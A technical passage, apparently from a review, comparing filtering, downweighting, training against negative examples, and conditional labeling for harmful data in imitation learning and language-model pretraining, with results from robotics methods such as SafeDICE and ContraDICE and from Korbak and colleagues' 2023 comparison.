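Hu and colleagues used β = 5 when they fine-tuned a language model this way, after rescaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer one standard deviation better than average had a weight of 1.22, and one equally far below average had 0.82. GPT-4 gave the resulting model an average rating of 5.62, compared with 6.05 for a filtered version and 6.45 for the model they had started from. The training data included answers that people had rejected in earlier comparisons, and such mild weights would have taught the model to imitate those answers almost as strongly as the good ones. That probably explains some of the decline, and a smaller β might have done better. The ratings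 were for helpfulness, so they provide little evidence about harm.

Raw scores also mix up the quality of an action with the difficulty of the situation. Imagine a driver whose brakes fail. The best available action might score −5 and the typical one −8, while on an empty road even a careless driver scores about 0. Reward weighting would give the skillful emergency maneuver less weight than the careless cruising. Advantage-weighted regression corrects for this by subtracting *V*(*s*), the score expected in that situation, and uses the weight

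$$\exp\bigl((R - V(s))/\beta\bigr).$$

The emergency maneuver now has an advantage of +3. The subtraction matters in a neural network because situations share parameters, so the weights in one situation affect what the network learns for others. It would change nothing in a lookup table, because it multiplies the weights of all actions in a situation by the same factor. Some versions filter the actions instead of weighting them exponentially, keeping only those with a positive advantage.

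Both methods need trustworthy scores, and advantage weighting also needs a good estimate of *V*. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) found that MARWIL, a version of reward weighting for fixed recordings, performed poorly on the paper's robotics tasks.

### Three methods from robotics

Three methods published between 2022 and 2024 became standard baselines for learning from a few trusted recordings and a large pool of mixed ones. None of them requires scores.

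In *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) train the policy and the classifier together. The classifier's inputs include the probability the current policy gives each action, which helps it estimate whether an expert would have taken that action. Its training also accounts for good examples in the pool, so it doesn't learn to reject everything that lacks a trusted label.

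In one test with a simulated hopping robot, the trusted set held a single expert recording, and the pool held nine more expert recordings among 1,000 random ones. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the weighting method scored 86.7. Cloning the trusted recording alone scored 24.2, and cloning the pool scored 2.3. With seven trusted recordings, the weighting method scored 87.2 and cloning the trusted set scored 74.8, so weighting helped most when trusted data was scarcest.

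The weighted method scored highest on 27 of 36 tasks, but on only 6 of the 12 where the pool covered many levels of skill. On one of those 12, a running-robot task, plain cloning of the pool scored 36.8 and the weighted method 29.0. Down-weighting imperfect recordings can apparently lose useful examples, much as filtering does.

*DemoDICE* (Kim et al., 2022) introduces a method that considers which situations a policy will reach as well as which actions it takes. The method looks for a pattern of situations and actions close to the experts', with a penalty for straying from the recorded data, and derives the weights from that pattern. It reduces an unstable optimization problem, in which two networks are trained against each other, to a convex one, which has no false minimum where training can get stuck.

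When Xu, Zhan and colleagues tested DemoDICE on a simulated walking robot, it scored 105.0 with a pool of mostly random recordings but only 0.2 with a pool of varied quality. They attribute the low score to DemoDICE's penalty, which they consider too conservative when the pool contains many poor recordings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pool that led to the score of 105.0 also contained mostly poor recordings.

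Yue and colleagues criticized both methods for judging an action by its resemblance to what experts do. Expert drivers, for example, rarely drift toward the edge of the road, so their recordings contain few examples of steering back. Yue and colleagues' method, ILID, instead judges an action by whether it leads to a situation that experts also reach. It finds expert-like situations in the pool, traces back to the actions that led to them, weights those actions and adds them to the training data. It beat earlier methods on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically scoring two to five times as high.

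Even a poor demonstration shows how the world responds to actions, and ILID makes the best use of this information. Ordinary weighted cloning can't use it directly, because the terms describing the world drop out of its objective. But checking whether a demonstration reaches a normal situation tests competence and can miss harm. For example, a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone is soon driving normally past the junction, where experts drive too.

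Later work has mostly tried to find better weights. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) learns to rank actions by something close to their advantage, so that good actions outside the experts' experience can keep a high weight. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) uses a simplified model of the world to search the pool for useful behavior. The 2026 robotics paper on distribution shift adds a term to the classifier's training objective to counter the bias from having so few trusted examples.

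### Do the weights last?

A theoretical objection to all of these methods is that example weights may stop mattering in a large enough network. Weights affect how a model trades off errors on different examples when it can't fit them all. A straight line can't pass through every point in a scattered cloud, for instance, so giving one point more weight pulls the line toward it. A neural network that can fit every point doesn't have to make this trade-off.

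Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They varied the weights from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the photographs, they found no clear relation between the weights and how often it gave that answer. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiment, and the effect again disappeared.

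The mathematical explanation applies to separable data, meaning data that the model can classify without any errors. Let *m* be the margin by which the model gets an example right. When the margin is large, an example of weight *w* contributes roughly

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

to the loss. A weight of 1/256 is therefore equivalent to adding log 256, or about 5.5, to the margin. That is a big change when margins are around 2. But on separable data the model can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, so the margins keep growing and 5.5 becomes negligible beside them. For simple linear models, training approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, and the position of that boundary doesn't depend on the weights.

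*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training with equal weights.) In a linear model with a squared loss, every update moves the parameters by some combination of the training examples, whatever the weights. If there are more parameters than examples and the examples are linearly independent, only one point reachable by such moves fits all the data. The weights affect the path training takes, but it ends at the same point. Zhai and colleagues prove nearly the same for very wide neural networks. A penalty on large parameters makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data.

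The theorem requires every weight to stay above zero, so it doesn't apply to filtering. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, unlike reweighting, removing some of the photographs of one animal had a lasting effect on the network's answers. If the theory carried over to language models, it would be a strong argument for filtering over downweighting.

There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over to pretraining. Different writers continue the same words in different ways, and no model can give every continuation a probability of 100%. The model therefore still has to make the trade-off that weights are supposed to settle. In the red light example, drivers in the same situation did different things, so a lower weight on violations permanently lowers the violation rate the model learns.

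Conflict between examples isn't enough to make the weights matter, though. Byrd and Lipton also mislabeled 5% of their photographs, so that similar images had contradictory labels. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorize each photograph separately. Long passages of text are also nearly unique, so a big enough network could in principle memorize how each one continues.

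The stronger reason is that pretraining usually stops long before that point. It passes over most text about once, while the fading took hundreds of passes over the photographs. The models in *Deep Ignorance* processed about 80 tokens for every parameter, which is far from the conditions the theorem describes. Zhai and colleagues list long training without early stopping among their strong assumptions. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, also connect the fading to a model's ability to separate its training data. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights still matter in their analysis when training stops after a finite number of steps.

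The effect of weighting examples is more likely to fade when a developer fine-tunes on a small dataset, but the usual number of passes is still low. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Under the most extreme weights, its answers took more than 100 passes to settle, compared with the three or four passes that are usual in fine-tuning. A developer who repeats a small dataset dozens of times therefore has much more reason to worry about fading than one who stops after three passes. Fading probably doesn't explain why reward weighting did poorly when Korbak and colleagues tried it in pretraining.

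### What a small weight still teaches

One objection is that any positive weight still teaches the harmful behavior, and it doesn't depend on how long training lasts. Hoang and colleagues apply this objection to discriminator-weighted cloning, DemoDICE and ILID. Their own method also trains the policy to move away from the bad demonstrations, and it beat such methods in their tests.

The method of Xu, Zhan and colleagues shows how much influence harmful examples can keep after being weighted down. It gives pool examples a weight of 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the classifier's output, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. The weights therefore run from 1.11 to 10, and even the worst recording counts for a ninth as much as the best. In the red-light pool, this weighting would leave a 1.2% chance of running the light even if the classifier made no mistakes, the same as the imperfect filter in the earlier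 example. A similar chance of a clumsy movement hardly matters for a robot, but a car would run about 12 of every 1,000 red lights it met.

Smaller weights reduce the rate of violations but don't bring it to zero. With a weight of 0.01 on each of the 100 violations, the learned chance of a violation is 1/901, or about 0.1%. That may be acceptable for rudeness, but not for an act that must never happen or for a language model that an attacker can query thousands of times.

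Down-weighting suits hazardous knowledge even less. An attacker may need only a fact that the model has half learned, and repetition can make up for a low weight. Dangerous documents often circulate in many copies, and under simple gradient descent with small steps, five copies at a weight of 0.2 have about the same effect as one copy at full weight.

Developers can combine the two treatments. Li and colleagues' training formula includes a cutoff below which an example's weight becomes zero, although in practice they set the cutoff to zero. With a positive cutoff, the worst examples would contribute nothing, and the late brakers would keep their reduced weights.

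## The case for training against harmful examples

Filtering removes a harmful recording from training, while giving it a small weight still trains the model to imitate it a little. Hoang and colleagues argue that records of bad behavior are valuable because they show what to avoid, but that offline imitation learning usually overlooks them. For example, using a recording of a driver pulling out in front of a truck as a negative example makes the model less likely to make that maneuver.

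This information is most useful in situations with no good recordings. A policy has no careful driver to imitate there, but one recorded crash would rule out at least one dangerous action.

Bad examples may also be easier to label than good ones. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) mentions recordings from vehicles that have had accidents and toxic messages that chatbot users report. People don't report uneventful drives, so a company might find 50 recordings that are certainly bad sooner than 50 that are certainly good.

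A negative example usually carries less information than a positive one, though, because ruling out one token leaves a language model with thousands of others. Developers therefore combine negative examples with data that shows what to do instead.

### Penalizing single actions

The simplest way to use a negative example is the unlikelihood loss, the penalty from the red-light example. On its own, for a set *B* of marked actions, it is

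$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\sum_{(s,c) \in B} \log\bigl(1 - \pi(c \mid s)\bigr).$$

In a language model, *s* is the text so far and *c* is a token the model should not write next. The loss is 2.3 if the model gives that token a 90% chance and 0.1 if it gives it a 10% chance. With ordinary imitation, the two losses would be swapped.

Flipping the sign of the ordinary loss, so that training minimizes log π(*c* | *s*), seems simpler but gives a loss with no lower limit. Cutting a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million improves the flipped loss by 6.9, although the token was already negligible. The same change improves the unlikelihood loss by only 0.001. A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits. The unlikelihood loss lowers the marked token's logit with a gradient of size π, so its effect fades as the token becomes rare. The flipped loss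 has a gradient of size 1 − π, which is largest for tokens the model has already stopped writing, so training can go on distorting the model indefinitely.

Both losses require someone to mark which actions are harmful. In the sentence "you are an idiot", three of the four words are harmless. A driver who runs a red light also steers, signals and keeps to the lane for most of the trip. If the developer marks the whole recording as bad, the loss penalizes these harmless actions too.

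The loss is also better suited to discouraging harmful conduct than to removing hazardous knowledge. The model has to process a dangerous protocol for the loss to lower its probability, and the model may still know the protocol even if it is unlikely to write it out.

### Comparing whole policies

Robotics researchers avoid marking single actions by comparing how often good and bad demonstrators do each thing. If both signal equally often before a turn, signaling is no evidence of bad driving. The comparison uses a policy's visitation distribution, also called its stationary distribution, which Jang and colleagues define as

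$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The quantity *d* is the share of time the policy spends in situation *s* taking action *a*. The discount factor γ is slightly below one, so later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Because *d* depends on which situations the policy reaches as well as what it does in them, it can reflect harm that builds up gradually. A driver who keeps gaining speed spends more of the trip at dangerous speeds, even if no single press of the accelerator looks wrong.

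The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(d \,\|\, G) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\log\frac{d(s,a)}{G(s,a)}.$$

It is zero when the policy's visitation distribution *d* matches the good demonstrators' distribution *G*. It grows as the policy does more of what the demonstrators rarely do, and is infinite if the policy does anything they never do.

An obvious way to use bad demonstrations is to maximize the policy's divergence from their distribution. Jang and colleagues warn that this is very unstable because the divergence has no upper bound. For example, a driving policy could make it infinite by reversing down a motorway, if no bad driver in the data had done so. The flipped loss has much the same problem, since training never reaches a point where the policy is different enough.

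SafeDICE gets around the problem by subtraction. It needs a small set of demonstrations labeled as bad and a large unlabeled pool that mixes good and bad. If a share α of the pool comes from bad demonstrators, the pool's distribution is *U* = (1 − α)*P* + α*N*, where *P* is the good demonstrators' distribution and *N* the bad ones'. Rearranging gives

$$P = \frac{U - \alpha N}{1-\alpha},$$

and SafeDICE trains the policy to minimize its divergence from this estimate of *P*.

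α is unknown, but frequencies can't be negative, which limits how much SafeDICE can subtract. Suppose the drivers in the pool run 10% of red lights and the drivers labeled as bad run 50%. Then α can be at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and SafeDICE uses that maximum. After the subtraction, the frequency of running the light is (0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0, and the frequency of stopping is (0.9 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.8 = 1. SafeDICE recovers the right behavior even though half of the bad drivers' recorded actions were lawful stops. An unlikelihood loss on the same recordings would have penalized stops as often as violations.

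The estimate is accurate if bad demonstrators often do something that good ones almost never do. On five simulated control tasks, policies trained with SafeDICE were safer than those trained with the other methods on nearly every safety measure, usually without doing the task worse.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, objected that what remains after the subtraction may not be worth imitating, particularly if the pool is poor. Their method needs the same labels but goes back to maximizing the distance from the bad demonstrations. It learns a reward function along with a policy trained to maximize that reward. The reward is low for what the bad demonstrators did, and a regularizing term constrains it. The pool mainly makes the estimates more accurate, because it is much larger than the labeled set. Finally, the policy clones actions from the pool, with more weight on those that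 lead to higher predicted reward.

The main tests used simulated robots that reach goals or press buttons and incur a cost for touching hazards. The table gives results from the easiest of three data mixtures.

| Task | Measure | Cloning the pool | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | Return | 26.8 | 26.6 | 20.7 |
| | Cost | 42.7 | 36.3 | 23.5 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | Return | 25.9 | 23.0 | 8.8 |
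| | Cost | 92.9 | 66.5 | 12.2 |
| Car robot, pressing buttons | Return | 14.1 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| | Cost | 132.3 | 116.2 | 35.9 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost on every task, but some of the reduction came from doing less. The car robot's cost was 73% lower than that of a policy cloned from the pool, but its return, the measure of task success, was 84% lower. Its cost per point of return was therefore higher, at 15.6 compared with 9.4. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham attribute the low returns on the button tasks to the policy avoiding the undesired actions and having no high-return options left.

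Another of their results is the most direct evidence that deleting negative examples discards useful information. In two environments, UNIQ reached a lower safety cost than a policy cloned only from the safe demonstrations, which are what a perfect filter would leave. This is possible because imitation aims to match the safe demonstrators' level of risk, while training against negative examples can push a policy below that level.

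### A difference of two divergences

ContraDICE, the 2025 method from Hoang and colleagues, uses three kinds of data: a few good demonstrations, a few bad ones and a large unlabeled pool. With *G* and *B* as the visitation distributions of the good and bad demonstrators, it looks for the policy that minimizes

$$f(d) = D(d \,\|\, G) - \alpha\, D(d \,\|\, B).$$

The first term pulls the policy toward the good demonstrations, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones with strength α. Subtracting one divergence from another usually makes for a hard optimization problem, with many false minimums. Writing out the logarithms shows why this case is easier:

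$$f(d) = (1-\alpha)\sum_{s,a} d\log d \;-\; \sum_{s,a} d\,\log\frac{G}{B^{\alpha}}.$$

Both divergences contain the term *d* log *d*, so subtracting one from the other leaves (1 − α) *d* log *d*. The function *x* log *x* is convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere, and the second sum is linear in *d*, so the whole objective is convex as long as α is at most 1. Any minimum that training finds is then the best one. If α is above 1, the first sum curves downward and this is no longer guaranteed. Hoang and colleagues point out that the cancellation is specific to KL divergence and may fail for related measures.

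A simplified case shows what the objective favors. If every action leads to the same next situation, the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the slope of *f* equal to a constant for every action gives, for α below 1,

$$d \;\propto\; \left(\frac{G}{B^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose good demonstrators choose among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and bad demonstrators with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. At α = 0.5, the formula becomes *G*²/*B*. The three values are 0.49/0.1 = 4.9, 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 and 0.01/0.7 ≈ 0.014, and dividing each by their sum gives the policy's probabilities.

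| α | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (imitate the good demonstrators) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.813 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.958 | 0.039 | 0.003 |

The third action, which the bad demonstrators favored, falls from 10% to 0.3%. The second action also falls, from 20% to 4%, even though good and bad demonstrators chose it equally often. The objective exaggerates the differences between the two groups, which reduces harmless variety in the policy as well as harmful behavior.

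It can also exaggerate accidents of the data. For example, good demonstrators might take three actions 89%, 10% and 1% of the time, while bad ones take them about 30%, 70% and 0.01% of the time. At α = 0.5, the formula would give the third action a probability of 27%. With only ten bad recordings, an ordinary action could easily look this rare among bad demonstrators by chance.

Real tasks have consequences that unfold over time, so ContraDICE needs more machinery. Two classifiers estimate how common each action is among the good and the bad demonstrators relative to the pool, by the density-ratio method that weighted cloning also uses. The method combines their outputs into a score,

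$$\Psi = \log\frac{G}{U} - \alpha\log\frac{B}{U},$$

where *U* is now the distribution of the good demonstrations and the pool together. From these scores it learns a function *Q*, which estimates the long-run value of each action. It then clones the combined data, weighting each action by exp(*Q*/β), as in reward-weighted regression.

These weights are always positive. Hoang and colleagues criticized earlier methods for imitating poor demonstrations with smaller weights, but the last step of their own method does the same, and they acknowledge that it may give high weights to poor actions. SafeDICE and UNIQ also end with weighted cloning. In all three methods the negative examples change the weights, so the practical difference from ordinary downweighting is smaller than one would expect from the objectives.

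### The 18-dataset comparison

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on nine simulated tasks: four kinds of robot locomotion, four tasks for a robot hand and one in a kitchen. Each task had two data mixtures, for a total of 18 datasets. The good set always contained one expert trajectory, meaning one complete recording. The bad set contained 10 trajectories for locomotion and 25 for the other tasks. The pool combined a full set of lower-quality recordings with 30 expert trajectories for locomotion, 100 for the hand and one for the kitchen. Random behavior scores 0, and the experts averaged about 104.

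| Method | Labeled data besides the pool | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the one expert trajectory (no pool) | Good | 2.9 |
| Cloning the pool | None | 26.4 |
| SMODICE | Good | 21.2 |
| ILID | Good | 32.4 |
| ReCOIL | Good | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without negatives | Good | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| Discriminator weighting, adapted for negatives | Good and bad | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

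SMODICE and ReCOIL, like ILID, use a few expert demonstrations to extract good behavior from a mixed pool. The fairest way to measure what negative examples add is to compare ContraDICE with and without them, a difference of 15.3 points. The version with negative examples scored higher on all 18 datasets, but about two-thirds of the total gain came from five of them. On one of those five, in which the robot hand moves a ball to a target, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. On a dataset in which the hand opens a door, it rose only from 104.7 to 105.0.

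The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of the negatives. Hoang and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 0.8 across datasets, while the version without negatives is the same method with α fixed at zero. If they chose each α by its results, they had more chances to get a good result with negatives than without. Even so, tuning alone is unlikely to explain the large gain on the ball task.

Even without bad demonstrations, ContraDICE beat ReCOIL by 22 points, so the underlying algorithm mattered more than the bad data. The adapted weighting method had the same good and bad demonstrations as ContraDICE but did worse than cloning the pool without labels, so bad demonstrations evidently help only when the method suits them. SafeDICE also did worse than cloning the pool, but it had no expert trajectory to learn from, so its score is weak evidence of how well it uses bad demonstrations.

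Even for ContraDICE, a good demonstration was worth more than a bad one. It needed either one expert trajectory and about ten bad ones to reach its best performance, or three to five expert trajectories and no bad ones. Hoang and colleagues estimate from this that two to five bad trajectories can replace one good one. When they supplied more expert trajectories on the locomotion tasks, ILID overtook ContraDICE without negatives. They attribute this to ILID discarding transitions that don't connect to good behavior, which is a form of filtering.

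These results are weak evidence about safety, because most of the "bad" demonstrations were incompetent rather than dangerous. For locomotion, they came from random or half-trained policies. For the robot hand, some were recordings of people, which counted as bad because the people did the task less well than the expert policies. The scores measured only success at the task, so a method that learned to run fast and recklessly could have scored well.

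These results also don't show that negative examples beat filtering. Cloning only the one expert trajectory is an extreme filter that discards every other expert trajectory in the pool along with the bad ones. A good filter would have kept up to 100 more expert trajectories, and the comparison has no baseline that cloned them.

### Results on safety costs

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) tested negative examples on tasks where the bad behavior was unsafe but successful. The method needs a few demonstrations that do the task well but break safety rules by a wide margin, and a large pool of demonstrations that also do the task well but vary in safety. SafeDICE's derivation treats everything in the pool as either good or bad, whereas OSIL allows for behavior in between, such as driving that is only somewhat reckless.

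OSIL first learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each action. It trains this cost model so that the costs in a bad trajectory add up to more than those in a trajectory from the pool. Some of these comparisons are wrong, since the pool contains unsafe trajectories too, but the bad set is more dangerous on average. A second network, the cost critic *Q*<sub>c</sub>, predicts the total future cost of an action. The policy then minimizes

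$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{U}\bigl[\log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr] \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_c(s_0, \pi(s_0))\bigr],$$

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is a starting situation. The first term clones the pool, and the second penalizes the policy for choosing actions with a high predicted cost. The strength α rises automatically when the policy's choices look more dangerous than the recorded ones. Because the penalty applies to what the policy itself would do, it can steer the policy toward a safer action that nobody recorded. This makes it a more literal form of training against harm than reweighting the pool, but it relies on the critic being right about actions for which it has no data.

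The experiments covered six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with hazards to avoid, and each used 50 unsafe trajectories. Cloning the pool did the tasks well but violated the safety constraints often, and SafeDICE did about the same on most tasks. OSIL reduced violations to roughly the level of a benchmark method that had access to the true rewards and safety costs. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed the best alternative by a factor of nearly 2.8 on average. That factor depends on their scale, which sets zero at the benchmark's level of violations rather than at no violations. Still, the result shows that negative examples can reduce actual safety violations while the policy continues to do the task.

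The improvement depended on the number of negative examples and the accuracy of the labels. On the one task where Burnwal and colleagues varied the number, OSIL became less safe as they cut the unsafe trajectories from 50 to 5. It also got worse as they raised the share of mislabeled trajectories toward 50%, though it still beat the alternatives at 20%.

The most serious failure came when the negative examples were both unsafe and bad at the task, and the pool also included unsuccessful trajectories. No method produced safe behavior on either of the two tasks tested. Burnwal and colleagues explain that a robot can fail in countless ways, such as standing still, circling or heading in the wrong direction, and a small set of examples can't cover them all. The best negative example for safety therefore resembles good behavior in everything except the harm. For instance, a recording of a skilled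 driver running a red light isolates the violation much better than one of a beginner who runs the light while stalling and swerving.

OSIL was not compared with filtering unsafe trajectories out of the pool and cloning the rest. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) allows a rougher comparison. It tested many methods on 38 simulated tasks with a limit on safety cost. SafeDICE, which learned from unsafe demonstrations, met the limit on 18 tasks. Filtered cloning, which kept only the examples that a safety classifier accepted, met it on 19. The two methods had different information, since the classifier learned from the pool and ten safe demonstrations per task, so the near tie doesn't show that the approaches are equally good. But it does suggest that using negative examples doesn't guarantee better results than a filter, even an imperfect one. *DexDICE* did not test OSIL, which might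 have done better than SafeDICE.

Seo and colleagues blame SafeDICE's violations on gaps in its unsafe demonstrations. A policy that learns only what to avoid can still do dangerous things that nobody demonstrated. DexDICE instead learns from ten safe demonstrations, which may be slow, and ten high-performing ones, which may be unsafe. It imitates the high-performing demonstrators but favors actions that its classifier recognizes as safe, so gaps in the safe demonstrations make it too cautious rather than unsafe. It met the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks.

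They also tried DexDICE on a real wheeled robot that had to drive around two obstacles. In ten trials, it reached the goal every time, in about 17 seconds, and never came dangerously close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the safe demonstrations alone reached the goal eight times and took 36 seconds when it did. The filtered version was as fast as DexDICE but reached the goal only six times, and it spent 6.4% of its time too close to an obstacle. Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an ideal version of DexDICE would almost certainly never enter an unsafe region. This guarantee doesn't cover the trained policy, because it gives every possible action at least a small probability.

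## The case for keeping harmful examples under a label

Unlike the other treatments, conditional training lets a model learn to imitate harmful examples at full weight, but labels them with a "bad" marker that the developer avoids when generating text. The argument is that harmful text also contains a lot worth learning. An abusive post about car repairs, for example, may give correct advice about brakes. Korbak and colleagues add that good text is already scarce, and that earlier studies had linked filtering to weaker abilities and stronger social biases. They concluded that developers should bring human preferences into pretraining but leave the offending text in the data.

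Labels may also help a model cope with hostile surroundings. Let *h* be the text so far and *x* the next sentence. A model trained by plain imitation learns the mixture

$$p(x \mid h) = p(\text{bad} \mid h)\,p(x \mid h, \text{bad}) + p(\text{good} \mid h)\,p(x \mid h, \text{good}).$$

If 80% of the replies in abusive threads are abusive, a plain model that continues such a thread will write abuse about 80% of the time. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar equation in *Steerable by Design* to point out that whoever writes the context controls the model's estimate of what kind of text comes next. The good marker fixes that estimate in advance, leaving only *p*(*x* | *h*, good), the distribution of replies people write when they answer abuse politely. A filter that removes whole documents would probably delete these threads, including the polite replies.

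In his doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats alignment in general as a matter of conditioning. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto p(\text{good} \mid x)\,p(x),$$

where *p*(*x*) is the distribution of human text and *p*(good | *x*) is the chance that *x* satisfies people's preferences. Most methods start with a finished model of *p*(*x*) and adjust it afterwards. Conditional pretraining learns the left-hand side directly. As in the red-light example, a perfect filter would leave the same distribution, so labels have an advantage only if practice on the bad text helps the network learn it.

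### From scores to markers

Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences, or into lines if it was code, then scored each piece automatically. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on internet comments. For personal data, a detector counted names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character. For code, a checker counted violations of PEP 8, Python's official style guide.

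Each piece then received a good or bad marker, depending on whether its score exceeded a threshold. For personal data and code style the threshold was zero, so a single detected violation made a sentence or line bad. For toxicity, a sentence counted as bad if its estimated probability of being toxic was above about 0.06%, so the bad marker must have covered many harmless sentences.

Training then proceeds as usual. The markers are ordinary tokens, so the model also learns to predict them, which means estimating from the text so far whether the next sentence will be bad. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences unmarked because this slightly improved the model's general ability and barely worsened its behavior.

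To generate text, the researchers gave the model the good marker first and set the probability of the bad marker to zero, so that the model couldn't write the bad marker and switch to bad text. When writing code, the model could put a new good marker before each line, and the researchers deleted these markers from the output. For prose they blocked both markers, so only the first sentence of a sample directly followed a good marker. The samples were at most 128 tokens long, and the marker's influence might fade in longer texts.

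Earlier systems usually put one label on a whole document. Korbak and colleagues found that labeling each sentence worked substantially better. This makes sense for a post with nine civil sentences and one insult, since a single label would misdescribe either the insult or the rest of the post.

### Asking for a high score

Robotics researchers use the same idea in return-conditioned policies. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that learns from sequences of rewards, situations and actions. At test time the user specifies a high reward, and the system produces the kind of action that went with high rewards in its training data. Korbak and colleagues compare their "good" marker to specifying a high reward.

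Labeling text by toxicity has an advantage over labeling actions by their reward, which can depend on luck. A driver who runs a red light and meets no other cars may get home early and earn a high score, so a policy conditioned on high scores could learn to run red lights. A toxicity score depends only on the sentence, so luck doesn't affect it, though classifier errors can.

A numerical label also allows a user to ask for a score that rarely occurs in the data. Hu and colleagues asked for a score of 5.0 at test time, although most of their training examples scored between −2.5 and 2.5. They got good answers, but the method doesn't guarantee a sensible response to such a request. If the labels are just two markers, the developer only asks for a marker the model has seen many times.

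### The 2023 comparison

Korbak and colleagues compared plain imitation with five alternatives: filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood, reward weighting and advantage weighting. Every model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal data and writing Python code in the recommended style. The filter removed whole documents with poor average scores, so the model made several passes over the rest to reach the same number of tokens.

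To measure behavior, they generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same programs that had scored the training data. To measure ability, they calculated the KL divergence of each model's output from GPT-3's, assuming that a small model is more capable if it is closer to GPT-3, a much larger model. This measure somewhat favors models trained by plain imitation, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 that way.

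Conditional training cut the average toxicity score by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. No other method beat it on behavior or ability without doing worse on the other, and it was the only method for which this was true on all three tasks.

Filtering was a strong second overall, ranking first or second on behavior in every task and beating conditional training on code style. However, it reduced ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks, personal data and code style. Behavior was still improving under both filtering and conditional training when the data ran out.

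Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on personal data or code style. The penalty strength was only 0.01 for code style, compared with 1 for the other tasks, which probably explains part of the difference.

Reward weighting and advantage weighting improved behavior only slightly and greatly reduced ability. Much of reward weighting's weak effect on behavior was due to its settings. Toxicity scores ran from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so even the most toxic sentence kept a weight of *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.37. For personal data, β was 10, so a sentence with one detected item in every ten characters would still have had a weight of 0.99, which is almost plain imitation. Korbak and colleagues chose these values after trying several, so steeper weights may have reduced ability too much. But the result is weak evidence against giving clearly harmful text much smaller weights.

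They also fine-tuned the prose models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark to see how much each model had learned about language in general.

| Pretraining method | Average GLUE score, toxicity models | Average GLUE score, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
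| Advantage weighting | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward weighting | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model with no pretraining scored 53.4, so the reward-weighted toxicity model had apparently learned very little. Batch size may be the cause, rather than the weighting itself. On toxicity, both weighting methods used batches of 1,024 examples while the other methods used 64, so they made only a sixteenth as many updates with the same number of tokens. On personal data, where every method used batches of 64, the differences were small.

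Conditional training and filtering also differ by only about half a point and one point in the two columns, respectively. These scores support the claim that labels preserve general ability, but they don't show that this filter seriously damaged it.

Conditional training did less well on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. All the treatments scored below plain imitation there, except that filtering matched it on one measure, which counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passes the tests. Filtering, reward weighting and advantage weighting all matched or beat conditional training.

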